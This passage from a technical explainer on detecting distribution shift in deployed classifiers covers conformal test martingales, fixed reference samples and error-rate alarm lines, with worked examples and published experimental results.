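| 3 | 0.05 | 0.807 | 0.334 | 0.090 | 1.230 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.562 | 0.334 | 0.121 | 1.017 |

The first p-value leaves the capital unchanged because the two opposite bets are still the same size and cancel out. By the third case, most of the capital is in the account that has been growing, so a small p-value brings a clear gain. The large p-value in the fourth case causes a loss slightly larger than that gain.

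If every p-value is 0.1, a gambler who puts all her capital on e = −1 multiplies it by 1.4 with each case and passes 100 after 14 cases. The Jumper takes 18 cases because it starts with only a third of its capital on that bet. Even a p-value of 0 multiplies the capital by at most 1.5, so a single unusual case can't raise it from 1 to 100. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, a 2026 description of a software package, recommends conformal martingales mainly for detecting lasting changes, and other methods for screening out single odd cases.

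When nothing has changed, the Jumper's capital slowly shrinks, and on a long stream it can become too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to handle. In a simulation by Vovk and colleagues, shortly before the 200,000th case, the capital reached the smallest number that such arithmetic can store, and the results after that were wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry recommends working with the logarithm of the capital, which avoids the problem.

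### Better bets

The Jumper responds only to a change in the average p-value. If a model's errors get larger in both directions, the signed errors of new cases rank near the top or bottom more often, but their average rank stays in the middle and the Jumper's capital does not grow. Hallberg Szabadváry replaces the straight lines with polynomials that can detect such patterns. For example, the bet 1 + ½(6p² − 6p + 1) multiplies the capital by 1.5 when p is 0 or 1 and by 0.75 when p is ½.

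The original martingales bet only on small p-values, multiplying the capital by κp^(κ−1) for each p-value p, with κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by about 0.53. On the handwritten digits, a plain average over all values of κ ended with a capital of 2.18 × 10¹⁰. The figure of 4.71 × 10¹⁸ came from a more elaborate version that could switch between values of κ and skip some bets.

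Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, proposed a way to bet on any departure of the p-values from uniformity. Vovk's review shows that the logarithm of the capital grows fastest, on average, if the betting function equals the true probability density of the next p-value. This rule is called Kelly betting.

Suppose the classifier's score is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its error rate jumps from 5% to 25% after a long normal period. Wrong answers have p-values between 0.95 and 1, so 25% of new p-values now fall in that range. The density of new p-values is therefore 0.25/0.05 = 5 in that range and 0.75/0.95 = 0.79 elsewhere. A gambler who bets according to this density would typically increase her capital from 1 to 100 in about 20 cases. She would need about 100 cases if she put all her capital on the Jumper's linear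 bet on large p-values. That bet pays almost as much for a p-value of 0.9 as for one of 0.99, although only the second comes from an error.

The gambler doesn't know the new error rate in advance, but she can estimate the density from past p-values. Vovk did this for 740 absences from work at a Brazilian courier company. He sorted the p-values into ten bins, added ten imaginary ones to each bin to keep the early bets cautious, and bet in proportion to the counts. The capital ended at 100.50, compared with 0.00841 when he shuffled the absences. Large p-values had become more common because later absences looked less strange than earlier ones, so a gambler betting only on small p-values would have missed the change.

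Vovk obtained a final capital as high as 3,446.75 with other settings. The limit on false alarms applies to one score and one betting method chosen beforehand. An operator who tries several scores or betting methods on the same stream and reports the highest capital loses that protection.

### Red wine after white

The wine experiments in the previous section used the Wine Quality dataset, which contains 4,898 white and 1,599 red wines. The models predict each wine's quality, rated from 0 to 10, using eleven measured attributes such as alcohol and residual sugar.

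Vovk and colleagues set aside 1,599 white wines for a comparison run with no distribution shift. They divided the other 3,299 into three folds and used each in turn as the calibration sample, training a model on the other two. This gave three martingales, each run on its roughly 1,100 calibration wines in random order and then on the red wines. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and the score was its signed error, the true rating minus the predicted one.

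All three martingales began to rise steeply soon after the switch to red wine and ended near 10⁷⁰, an average gain of about 11% per red wine. In the comparison run, where more white wines followed the calibration sample, the martingales fell. An operator who raises the alarm as soon as any of the three passes 100 has at most a 3% chance of ever raising a false alarm, because each martingale contributes at most 1%.

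The 10⁷⁰ shows beyond doubt that the order of the wines matters, but it doesn't measure how much worse the predictions became. The capital keeps multiplying as long as the new cases differ noticeably from the old, so even a small change can produce an enormous figure if it lasts long enough. When Vovk and colleagues used the absolute error instead, one of the three martingales stopped growing after about 900 red wines, because by then red wine made up much of the history. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, avoid this levelling off by comparing new cases with a fixed reference sample, as the next section explains.

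### How the score affects the delay

For an operator, the time to an alarm matters more than the final capital. The delays quoted in the previous section come from a second experiment by Vovk and colleagues, which used 1,000 white wines for training, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 red wines for testing. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each score, using the Simple Jumper and an alarm level of 100. The delay is the number of red wines up to the alarm.

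| Score | Uses the true rating | Median delay | Middle half of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training wine | no | 29 | 26 to 32 |
| Signed error, neural network | yes | 55 | 44 to 72 |
| Signed error, random forest | yes | 70 | 56 to 87 |
| Absolute error, neural network | yes | 88 | 62 to 143 |
| PIT value, random forest | yes | 199 | 133 to 375 |
| Absolute error, random forest | yes | 222 | 131 to 538 |
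| Absolute error, support vector regression | yes | 720 | 300 to no alarm |

In the last row, at least a quarter of the runs raised no alarm. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, two other alarm rules explained in the section on alarm levels, gave similar delays at the levels tested.

Part of each delay comes from capital that the Jumper lost before the change. In simulations without a change, it lost about 0.4% of its capital per case. At that rate, 1,000 normal white wines would reduce the capital to about 0.02, and the capital would then have to grow 5,000-fold to reach 100. Vovk and colleagues note in the published version of their paper that the operator can reset the capital to 1 at the end of the calibration sample. The guarantee still holds because betting on the new cases starts afresh.

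Taking the absolute value of the error more than tripled the random forest's delay, from 70 to 222. This is probably because the model erred mostly in one direction on red wines, and the absolute value discards the direction. Suppose errors on old cases follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the shift moves the curve up by half a standard deviation. The average p-value then rises from 0.5 to 0.64 with signed errors, but only to 0.54 with absolute errors. At 0.54, the Jumper's bet on large p-values loses slightly in the long run. Hallberg Szabadváry's description of the Jumper also includes bets of half the size, with e = −½ and ½, and these would still gain.

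The Jumper can't detect from signed errors that a model's errors have grown equally in both directions. Absolute errors have an advantage in that case, so the wine results don't show that signed errors are the best choice for every model.

### Why the fastest score can raise a needless alarm

The distance score was the fastest, although it ignores the ratings. Red wines evidently differ from white ones more consistently in their measured attributes than in the model's errors. The score would raise the same alarm even if the model rated red wines perfectly.

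According to a theorem in *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values* (2025), the most powerful score is the likelihood ratio, the probability of a case under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. This helps to explain why a test can ignore the correct answers without loss. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that this ratio retains all the information in the raw data about the change, and calculate how much delay a poorer score adds.

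For a case with input x and correct answer y, the ratio is

[new probability of x × new probability of y given x] / [old probability of x × old probability of y given x].

Under covariate shift, the probability of the label y given the input x stays the same and cancels out, so the best score depends on the input alone and labels add no evidence of a change. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) discusses the best scores for this and other kinds of shift. If only the relation between inputs and labels changes, the input terms cancel instead, and no score based on inputs alone can detect the change, however large. Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, develops martingales for concept shift.

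The operator rarely knows the new distribution, so the likelihood ratio is mostly a guide to what a good score should look like. A classifier trained to tell different kinds of cases apart can help approximate it. Volkhonskiy and colleagues assumed that the data followed a bell curve and averaged over many possible sizes of the change. In their simulations, conformal martingales detected a shift in the mean about as fast as methods with partial knowledge of the two distributions. However, they had modified the martingales to keep the capital from falling too far, so the guarantee from Ville's inequality no longer holds.

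Podkopaev and Ramdas give an example of a harmless covariate shift. The inputs are points spread evenly over a square at launch, and later they concentrate near one corner. The rule that assigns the correct answers doesn't change, so a model that separated the classes well still does. Whether the test detects this shift can depend on the score, even among scores that ignore the correct answers. If the score is a point's horizontal position, the average p-value falls from 0.5 to about 0.33, and the Jumper would typically reach 100 within about 50 cases. The distance score would barely change, because the training points cover the square evenly and a new point is about equally close to one wherever it lands.

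The classifier's confidence is the easiest score to collect because it is available immediately for every case. But it can't reveal a rise in the error rate to 25% if the distribution of confidence stays the same. A score based on errors can reveal the rise, but it can be computed only once the correct answers are known. An operator can run one martingale on each score and raise the alarm when either passes 200, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 1%. An alarm from the confidence score alone is a good reason to check some of the classifier's answers by hand before changing the model.

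### Feeding in new cases in shuffled batches

Even a well-chosen score can raise false alarms if cases arrive in a regular pattern, such as the harder cases arriving at night in the previous section. Vovk and colleagues suggest grouping new cases into batches of reasonable size and randomly shuffling the cases within each batch before adding them to the test. The batches stay in chronological order, so a lasting change still appears as a difference between earlier and later batches.

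For a classifier whose cases are harder at night, a batch should cover at least one full day. With six-hour batches, a batch of night cases would follow a batch of day cases, and shuffling within each batch would not remove the daily cycle. If weekends also differ from weekdays, the batch has to cover a week.

Longer batches delay the alarm because the monitor can't process a case until its batch is complete. If a shift begins partway through a batch, shuffling also mixes the new cases with normal ones, which weakens the first evidence of the shift. A disturbance that begins and ends within one batch may leave too little evidence to raise an alarm.

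Shuffling doesn't make related cases independent, so the operator still has to merge duplicates, such as the four copies from the faulty upload, before shuffling. Replaying a normal period with the planned batch size, as described in the previous section, shows whether any remaining pattern is strong enough to set off the alarm.

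## Comparing new data with a fixed reference sample

The standard conformal test martingale adds each new case to the pool it compares the next one with. This is harmless while the data are normal, but after a shift, shifted cases enter the pool and make later ones look ordinary, a problem called contamination. Comparing every new case with a fixed reference sample from normal operation prevents this, but the p-values are then no longer independent, so the betting has to change to keep its guarantee.

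### How contamination weakens the evidence

Suppose that n clean cases come first, followed by shifted cases that all score higher than every clean one. When the kth shifted case arrives, the pool contains n + k cases, counting the new one. The new case ranks above all n clean cases, and its place among the k shifted ones is random. Its p-value is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere in the top k/(n + k) of the interval from 0 to 1. With 100 clean cases, the signal fades like this:

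| Shifted case | Range of its p-value | Average p-value | Average multiplier of a linear bet on large p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.99 to 1 | 0.995 | 1.495 |
| 100th | 0.50 to 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 900th | 0.10 to 1 | 0.55 | 1.05 |

The shift is just as large at the 900th case as at the first. With 10,000 clean cases in the pool, the 900th p-value would still fall in the top 8%, so contamination matters most when a shift comes early. Contamination probably contributed to the missed alarms in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation with only 100 normal cases.

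Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, plotted the effect for a milder shift. They drew 100 reference scores and 300 monitored scores from a standard bell curve, then 2,000 more monitored scores from a curve one standard deviation higher. The p-values rose at once with both methods. They stayed high with the fixed sample, at an expected average of about 0.76, but drifted back towards 0.5 with the growing pool. The same arithmetic as above gives an expected average of about 0.54 for the growing pool by the end.

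### Why a frozen sample breaks the betting

Suppose the reference sample is a single score and the distribution of scores never changes. The first new score is above the reference score with probability 1/2. If it is, the second new score is also above the reference score with probability 2/3, not 1/2. The three scores can fall in six equally likely orders. In three of these the first new score is above the reference score, and in two of those three the second one is as well. When the first new score is above the reference score, the reference score is probably low, so the second new score is more likely to be above it too.

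Adding reference scores weakens the dependence but doesn't remove it. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that any two p-values from the same n reference scores have a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2). That is only about 0.001 for 1,000 reference scores, but it affects every pair. The paper also gives the effect on Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of many p-values. For large samples, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5% when there are three times as many new cases as reference cases, and it approaches 50% as the number of new cases grows further.

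Betting makes the problem worse because the gambler learns from past p-values. If the reference scores happen to be slightly low, new cases might have an average p-value of 0.51 indefinitely. A gambler who notices this can keep making money even though the distribution hasn't changed. In simulations by Shaer and colleagues, a martingale that treated such p-values as independent exceeded its false-alarm limit even with large reference samples. A growing pool avoids this because normal new cases gradually correct for an unrepresentative initial sample.

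### Charging each bet for uncertainty

The conditional conformal test martingale of Shaer and colleagues makes every bet pay for the possible error in the reference sample. Let p̂ be the share of reference scores at or below the new score. Apart from a tiny smoothing term, the gambler multiplies her capital by

1 + C[η(p̂ − 0.5) − |η|ε],

where she chooses η, the direction and size of the bet, before seeing the case. The term |η|ε is the charge, and the constant C = 1/(0.5 + ε) keeps the multiplier between 0 and 2.

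The size of the charge can come from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of n reference scores at or below any given level differs from the true probability by at most

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

and this holds at all levels at once. Now suppose that the gambler knew the true distribution. She could replace p̂ with the true probability p of a score at or below the new one. If scores are continuous and nothing has changed, p is uniform with an average of 0.5, so η(p − 0.5) has an expected value of zero. Using p̂ instead adds η(p̂ − p), which is at most |η|ε. The charge cancels this, so no bet can be expected to make money. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a false alarm for that particular reference sample.

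With 1,000 reference scores and δ = 10%, ε is about 0.039. A bet of η = 0.5 then multiplies the capital by about 1.34 if p̂ is 0.9, and by 0.96 if p̂ is 0.5. Shaer and colleagues choose η with an algorithm called online Newton step, which raises η after high values of p̂ and lowers it after low ones. They also set very small bets to zero so that the charge doesn't drain the capital during normal operation. Liu and colleagues keep the same charge but restart the betting regularly, which helps detect late shifts faster (see the section on alarm levels).

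If a shift moves the average of p̂ away from 0.5 by more than the average charge, and the shifted distribution then stays fixed, the alarm is certain to sound eventually. The bound on the expected delay grows roughly as 1/Δ², where Δ is the amount by which the movement exceeds the charge. If the movement is smaller than the charge, no constant bet gains in the long run. For example, shifting a normal distribution up by a tenth of a standard deviation raises the average of p̂ to about 0.528. This movement of 0.028 is smaller than a charge of 0.039, but with 4,000 reference scores the charge falls to 0.019 and the shift becomes detectable.

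### The exact law for the next rank

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, keep the reference sample fixed but avoid the penalty by calculating how the p-values depend on each other and setting the odds accordingly. A new case has rank 1 if it scores below all n reference scores, and rank n + 1 if it scores above all of them.

The law of the next rank follows from counting gaps. Before the tth monitored case arrives, there are n reference scores and t − 1 monitored scores, which divide the number line into n + t gaps. If all the scores are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to fall into any gap. Rank j covers the stretch between two neighbouring reference scores, or beyond the last one at either end. Each past score in that stretch splits it once more, so it contains one gap more than the number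 of past scores there. The probability that the next rank is j is therefore

(1 + past count of j) / (n + t).

Kuang and Xia prove this for independent draws by treating the lengths of the stretches as unknown and updating them after each case. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2023) had already shown that the ranks behave like draws from a Pólya urn, and that the scores need only be exchangeable. Such an urn starts with one ball of each of n + 1 colours. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn again.

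The gambler can now divide her capital among the possible ranks in any proportions, as long as she chooses them using only past ranks. If she stakes a share q on the rank that occurs, and that rank had probability π under the law, her capital is multiplied by q/π. The expected multiplier is the sum of her shares, which is 1, so the game is fair. Kuang and Xia call her capital a predictive rank martingale.

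If a reference sample has only three confidence scores, 0.62, 0.81 and 0.93, a new score can rank from 1 to 4. Kuang and Xia's order bet gives these ranks the values −1/2, −1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, and subtracts the value expected under the law. A gambler betting on low confidence at full size multiplies her capital by 1 minus this difference.

| Case | Confidence | Probabilities of ranks 1 to 4 beforehand | Rank | Multiplier | Capital |
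|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 2/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 2/6, 2/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 1 | 1.39 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 3/7, 2/7, 1/7, 1/7 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.96 |

Before the third case, for instance, the expected value is −1/9. Rank 1 has the value −1/2, which is 0.39 lower, so the multiplier is 1.39. If the gambler had wrongly treated all four ranks as equally likely every time, her capital would have reached 3.94.

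The table also shows that the signal still fades, since rank 1 returns less each time it occurs. If every new score is above all n reference scores, the probability of the top rank at case t is t/(n + t), and the best possible bet returns (n + t)/t times the stake. The best bet with a growing pool returns the same amount. Kuang and Xia show that, for a shift present from the start, the average signal of a bet shrinks in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t), so it falls by about half after n cases. A long run of high ranks could come from a shift or from a reference sample that was low by chance, and each further high rank is likely under both explanations. Normal cases before the shift slow the fading because they help rule out a low reference sample.

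Freezing the sample makes the signal steadier. In the example where all shifted cases score higher, the rank is always the highest possible, whereas the p-values from a growing pool spread over an ever wider range. The conditional martingale's signal doesn't fade, because it accounts for the uncertainty through a deduction from each bet.

### Order bets and dispersion bets

Like the Simple Jumper, an order bet responds only to a change in the average rank, so it misses a shift that spreads scores equally in both directions. A classifier's confidence scores might spread this way if very easy and very hard cases both became more common.

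Kuang and Xia's dispersion bet is instead based on how far a rank is from the middle. If u is the rank rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the bet uses |2u − 1| − 1/2, which is highest at both ends and lowest at the centre. When a bell curve's standard deviation increases by 50%, the average of this quantity rises from 0 to about 0.13, while the average of u − 1/2, which the order bet uses, stays at 0.

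One simulation used 1,000 reference scores from a standard normal distribution and tested three symmetric shifts. One shift widened the distribution by half, and the other two replaced it with distributions that had the same variance but heavier tails. After 1,000 shifted cases, the dispersion bet had detected nearly all of these shifts, while the order bet, the conditional martingale and the standard martingale had detected almost none.

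An operator who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect can split the starting capital equally between the two bets. If one bet is worthless, the other has to reach 40 instead of 20 to raise an alarm at the 5% level. The added delay is small. For an upward shift of one standard deviation, this portfolio took 27 cases to detect the shift in 80% of runs, compared with 24 for the order bet alone.

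### A guarantee for most reference samples, or on average

With probability at least 1 − δ, the operator draws a reference sample for which the conditional martingale's chance of a false alarm is at most α. For the remaining samples, the guarantee sets no limit. Liu and colleagues therefore bound the overall probability of a false alarm by α + (1 − α)δ. With the values that Shaer and colleagues used in their simulations, α = 5% and δ = 10%, the bound is 14.5%. An operator who wants an overall limit of 5% could set δ to 2.5% and raise the alarm at a capital of 39 instead of 20, but the smaller δ also raises the charge.

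The predictive rank martingale directly limits the overall false-alarm probability to α, averaged over all the reference samples the operator could have drawn. For a particular sample, the probability can be higher. An average of 5% implies that at most 10% of samples have a false-alarm probability above 50%, but the operator can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Bates and colleagues point out that such an average guarantee may not satisfy someone who has to rely on a single sample. It suits an organisation that runs many monitors, each with its own reference sample, and wants to limit the total number of false alarms.

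A limit that holds for every reference sample would be better, but Kuang and Xia prove that it would make the test useless. If a test keeps its false-alarm probability below 5% for every reference sample and every distribution of the data, it detects any shift with a probability of at most 5%. This is because, for any reference sample and any shifted distribution, there is another distribution that is almost identical to the shifted one but puts a tiny extra probability on each value in the sample. This other distribution could have produced both the sample and the new cases without any shift, so the test may raise an alarm at most 5% of the time. New cases from the shifted distribution look almost the same, so the test can't raise an alarm more often for them either.

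The difference between the two guarantees may be small in practice for continuous scores. Kuang and Xia ran 10,000 simulations of 20,000 normal cases for reference samples of various sizes between 10 and 5,000, and none of the methods exceeded the 5% limit. They did find that the conditional martingale's overall rate exceeds its 1% level, at 1.2% or more, in a setting with just five reference scores and δ = 90%.

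Tied scores are a more serious problem. With the right-or-wrong score from the previous section and 5% of reference answers wrong, the conditional martingale assigns 0.95 to every right answer and 1 to every wrong one, so even normal cases look extremely high. Kuang and Xia tested it on scores of 0 and 1 drawn with equal probability and no shift. The conditional martingale raised a false alarm within 200 cases in all 5,000 runs. The order bet, which breaks ties at random, did so in 3.4% of runs. The operator can avoid this by attaching a random number to every score, including the reference scores, and using it to break ties before computing p̂.

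### Results with small reference samples

Kuang and Xia compared the methods on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. The score was the entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure. They ran 150 trials for each reference size, ten per corruption at its highest severity. The table gives the number of corrupted images needed to detect the shift in 80% of trials, with a nominal false-alarm limit of 5%.

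| Method | 20 reference images | 30 reference images | 50 reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive rank martingale, order bet | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Predictive rank martingale, portfolio | 40 | 28 | 26 |
| Standard conformal test martingale | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| Conditional conformal test martingale | not within 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

The size of ε explains the last row. In this experiment δ was 5%, so ε was about 0.30 with 20 reference images, 0.25 with 30 and 0.19 with 50. With 20 images, corrupted images had to rank, on average, above 80% of the reference images before the conditional martingale could grow steadily.

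The comparison with the standard martingale is harder to interpret because Kuang and Xia's version of it used smaller bets. Its capital could grow by at most 25% per case, so it needed at least 14 cases to reach 20. With the order bet, capital could grow by 50% on the first few bets. The gap between the two rows therefore reflects bet size as well as contamination.

The methods' detection speeds are closer when the reference sample is large. With 1,000 reference scores and an immediate shift of one standard deviation, the order bet needed 24 cases to reach 80% detection, the conditional martingale 30 and the standard martingale 37. Shaer and colleagues found that sample size also mattered with ImageNet-C, a set of larger corrupted photographs. Their method was faster than the standard martingale with 500 or 4,000 reference images, but not with 100. They suggest using about 500.

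### How the size of the reference sample limits detection

With few reference cases, even endless monitoring may fail to detect a shift. Kuang and Xia prove this by comparing two situations. In one, the reference cases come from the old distribution and the monitored cases from a new one. In the other, both come from the new distribution, so nothing has changed and the test may raise an alarm at most 5% of the time. The monitored cases have the same distribution in both situations, so only the n reference cases can help tell the two apart. The chance of detecting the shift can therefore be no higher than that of the best test on those n cases alone with the same 5% limit, even one designed with full knowledge of both distributions.

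For a bell curve that moves by μ standard deviations, this ceiling is

Φ(√n |μ| − 1.645),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and 1.645 corresponds to the 5% limit. With 20 reference cases and a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, the ceiling is about 38%. It applies to every test that keeps its false-alarm limit whatever the distribution of the data, however long the monitoring lasts. The ceiling rises to 68% with 50 reference cases and to 91% with 100. For a shift of a full standard deviation, 20 cases already allow more than 99%, which is why a small reference sample can be enough for severe image corruption.

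The same theorem applies to a score that records only whether an answer is right. If the error rate rises from 5% to 25%, a test with 20 reference answers can detect the rise at most about 81% of the time. With 50 reference answers, that maximum is above 99%. These limits apply to tests that estimate the normal error rate from the reference sample alone. An operator who tests the error rate against a fixed threshold, such as 10%, avoids them because the threshold doesn't have to be estimated.

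## Tracking the error rate against a tolerance

The operator of the classifier accepts a rise of 5 percentage points above the error rate at launch, but has to estimate the launch rate from a finite validation sample and the current rate from the cases that have arrived since. To allow for the uncertainty in both estimates, Podkopaev and Ramdas compare a deliberately low estimate of the current rate with a deliberately high estimate of the launch rate, and raise an alarm only when the first exceeds the second by more than the tolerance.

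### The procedure

The operator chooses a loss, a tolerance ε and a permitted probability δ of ever raising a false alarm. They divide δ into δ_S for the source risk and δ_T for the target risk, usually in equal halves. The monitor then works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, compute an upper confidence bound U_S on the source risk from labelled validation cases. The probability that U_S is too low must be at most δ_S.
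2. Add the tolerance. The sum U_S + ε is the alarm line, and it stays fixed.
3. After each new labelled case or batch, compute L_t, the lower end of a confidence sequence for the target risk. The probability that L_t is ever too high must be at most δ_T.
4. Raise the alarm as soon as L_t exceeds U_S + ε.

The operator computes the first bound once, so it only has to hold for a fixed sample size. The second bound has to hold at every check.

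The null hypothesis is R_T ≤ R_S + ε, as in the section on what the alarm should mean. If the data may drift, the running risk after t cases, R_T^(t), replaces R_T, and the hypothesis is that it stays within the limit at every t. The procedure also works for a relative tolerance, with (1 + ε)U_S as the alarm line, or for a fixed limit such as 10%, which needs no validation sample. All these versions require knowing the correct answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the same running risk, and the next section covers missing answers.

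### Why the false-alarm limit holds

The proof adds up the probabilities of two possible failures, a step known as the union bound. Suppose the null hypothesis is true. If neither confidence bound fails, then at every time t

L_t ≤ R_T ≤ R_S + ε ≤ U_S + ε,

so there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires that U_S is below the source risk, which has probability at most δ_S, or that L_t is above the target risk at some time, which has probability at most δ_T. The probability of a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T = δ. The same argument covers the running risk, with R_T^(t) in place of R_T.

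One part of the budget covers the risk that an unusually easy validation sample sets the alarm threshold too low, which later data cannot correct. The other part covers false alarms that arise from the later stream. For any validation sample that gives a valid U_S, the chance of a false alarm is at most δ_T. This guarantee resembles that of the conditional martingale in the previous section, which holds for most reference samples but not all.

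### The alarm line in the running example

Suppose the classifier acted alone on 1,000 validation cases and got 50 of them wrong. The developers must not have used these cases to choose the confidence threshold, because the threshold would then fit these cases better than new ones. With δ = 5%, each side has a budget of 2.5%.

The simplest upper bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1:

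U_S = 0.05 + √(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 1,000)) = 0.05 + √(3.689/2,000) ≈ 0.093.

Adding the tolerance of 0.05 puts the alarm line at about 14.3%. The line is higher than it needs to be because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance a loss between 0 and 1 can have, which is 0.25. At an error rate of 5%, the variance is only 0.0475.

If the loss is always 0 or 1, the operator can use the exact binomial bound. This is the largest error rate at which 50 or fewer errors in 1,000 cases would have at least a 2.5% chance of occurring. It is about 6.5%, so the alarm line drops to about 11.5%.

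On the target side, the operator needs to play only one betting game, the one against the alarm line itself. The lower bound L_t passes the line when the capital in that game reaches 1/0.025 = 40. If the true error rate is p and the line is m, the best fixed bet multiplies the capital by p/m after a wrong answer and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) after a right one. For p = 25% this gives:

| | Hoeffding bound | Exact binomial bound |
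|---|---|---|
| Alarm line | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| Multiplier after a wrong answer | 1.75 | 2.17 |
| Multiplier after a right answer | 0.875 | 0.848 |
| Average growth of the logarithm of the capital, per case | 0.0397 | 0.0695 |
| Cases until the capital reaches 40 | about 93 | about 53 |

In the first column, the average growth is 0.25 × ln 1.75 + 0.75 × ln 0.875 ≈ 0.0397. The logarithm has to rise from 0 to ln 40 = 3.689, which takes about 3.689/0.0397 ≈ 93 cases. The second column is calculated the same way. The delay in any one deployment can be very different from these figures because errors arrive irregularly. Its standard deviation is roughly 70 cases with the higher line and 40 with the lower one.

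A better bound on the source risk therefore shortens the delay by about 40 cases without any new data. A larger validation sample also shortens it. With 500 errors in 10,000 cases, the exact bound would put the line just under 10.5%, and the delay would fall to about 43 cases. An operator who sets a fixed limit of 10% can use the whole 5% budget on the stream and raise the alarm at a capital of 20, after about 32 cases.

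A high line hurts detection most when the shift is moderate. An error rate of 12% is harmful by the operator's definition, but it lies below the Hoeffding line, so a monitor using that line will probably never raise an alarm. The same rate lies just above the exact binomial line, where the capital grows so slowly that an alarm would typically take more than 30,000 cases.

A relative tolerance magnifies the uncertainty in the launch rate. Allowing the error rate to double also lets it rise from 5% to 10%, but the alarm line becomes twice the upper bound on the launch rate, or about 13.1%.

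Podkopaev and Ramdas compared several bounds on the simulated label shift described in the section on what the alarm should mean. They used 1,000 validation cases and up to 2,000 new cases, and repeated each test 250 times. Bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses detected more of the harmful shifts and needed fewer cases than Hoeffding's bound. The betting bounds from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) did best.

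### Why the loss must be bounded

Suppose a model's loss is 0 on almost every case, but one case in a million has a loss of 10 million. The risk is then 10, yet 1,000 validation cases would almost certainly all have a loss of 0. Without a known maximum loss, no finite sample can rule out such a case, so the operator can't compute a valid upper bound on the source risk. Logarithmic loss, a common choice, has this problem because it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which is infinite if that probability is 0.

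The betting bound on the target side requires only that losses are never negative, because a very large loss can only raise the capital of a gambler who bets on high risk. An operator with a fixed limit could therefore monitor a loss that has no maximum.

### Choosing a loss

Misclassification is the simplest loss. If some mistakes are worse than others, the operator can give each class its own weight and divide by the largest, which keeps all the losses between 0 and 1. For example, if missing a tumour is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the two mistakes get losses of 1 and 0.1.

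The Brier score measures the quality of the model's probabilities. It is half the sum of the squared differences between those probabilities and the outcome, where the correct class counts as 1 and every other class as 0. If a model gives one of two classes a probability of 80%, its score is 0.04 when that class is correct and 0.64 when it isn't. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that the expected score combines calibration error, how well the predictions separate cases, and how unpredictable the classes are to begin with. A higher score can therefore mean that the probabilities have become misleading or that the cases have become harder.

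Some models give a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The usual loss for these is miscoverage, which is 1 if the correct answer is missing from the set and 0 otherwise. A model can keep its miscoverage low by giving larger sets, so this loss does not show whether the sets are still small enough to be useful.

For a classifier that can defer, the operator wants the error rate among the cases it accepts. This rate is a ratio of two averages, the share of cases that are both accepted and wrong, and the share that are accepted. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) uses a way of turning a limit on this ratio into a limit on the average of a single bounded loss. With a limit of α, the loss for each case is

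[1 if accepted and wrong] − α × [1 if accepted] + α,

where each bracket is 0 if its condition fails. A wrong accepted answer then has a loss of 1, a right accepted answer 0 and a deferred case α. The average loss is at most α exactly when the error rate among accepted cases is at most α.

In a betting game against a mean of α, a deferred case scored as α multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(α − α) = 1, leaving it unchanged. The operator gets the same result by leaving deferred cases out, as the running example does. Either way, the monitor gives no warning if the classifier starts to defer nearly everything, so the operator should also track the share of deferred cases.

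### Experiments on corrupted images

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the procedure on MNIST-C, a set of artificially corrupted handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network on clean digits and set a tolerance of 10 percentage points for the error rate. The digits arrived in batches of 50, either clean or with one kind of corruption, and each setting ran 50 times. The error rate did not rise on clean digits. The corruptions included motion blur and zigzag lines drawn across the digit, but only translation, which moves the digit within the image, was consistently harmful. People would probably find translation the easiest corruption to cope with. Five newly trained networks gave the same result.

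The other experiment used CIFAR-10-C images with fog at three levels of severity. The underlying network was about 80.5% accurate on clean images. Podkopaev and Ramdas made it give sets of answers, and used 1,000 images to tune the sets so that, with 95% confidence, they missed the correct answer at most 10% of the time. They used another 1,000 images to compute the upper bound on the source risk. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, only the heaviest fog was consistently harmful. When they tuned the sets for 5% miscoverage instead, the sets became larger and fog did less damage, but the heaviest fog still raised alarms.

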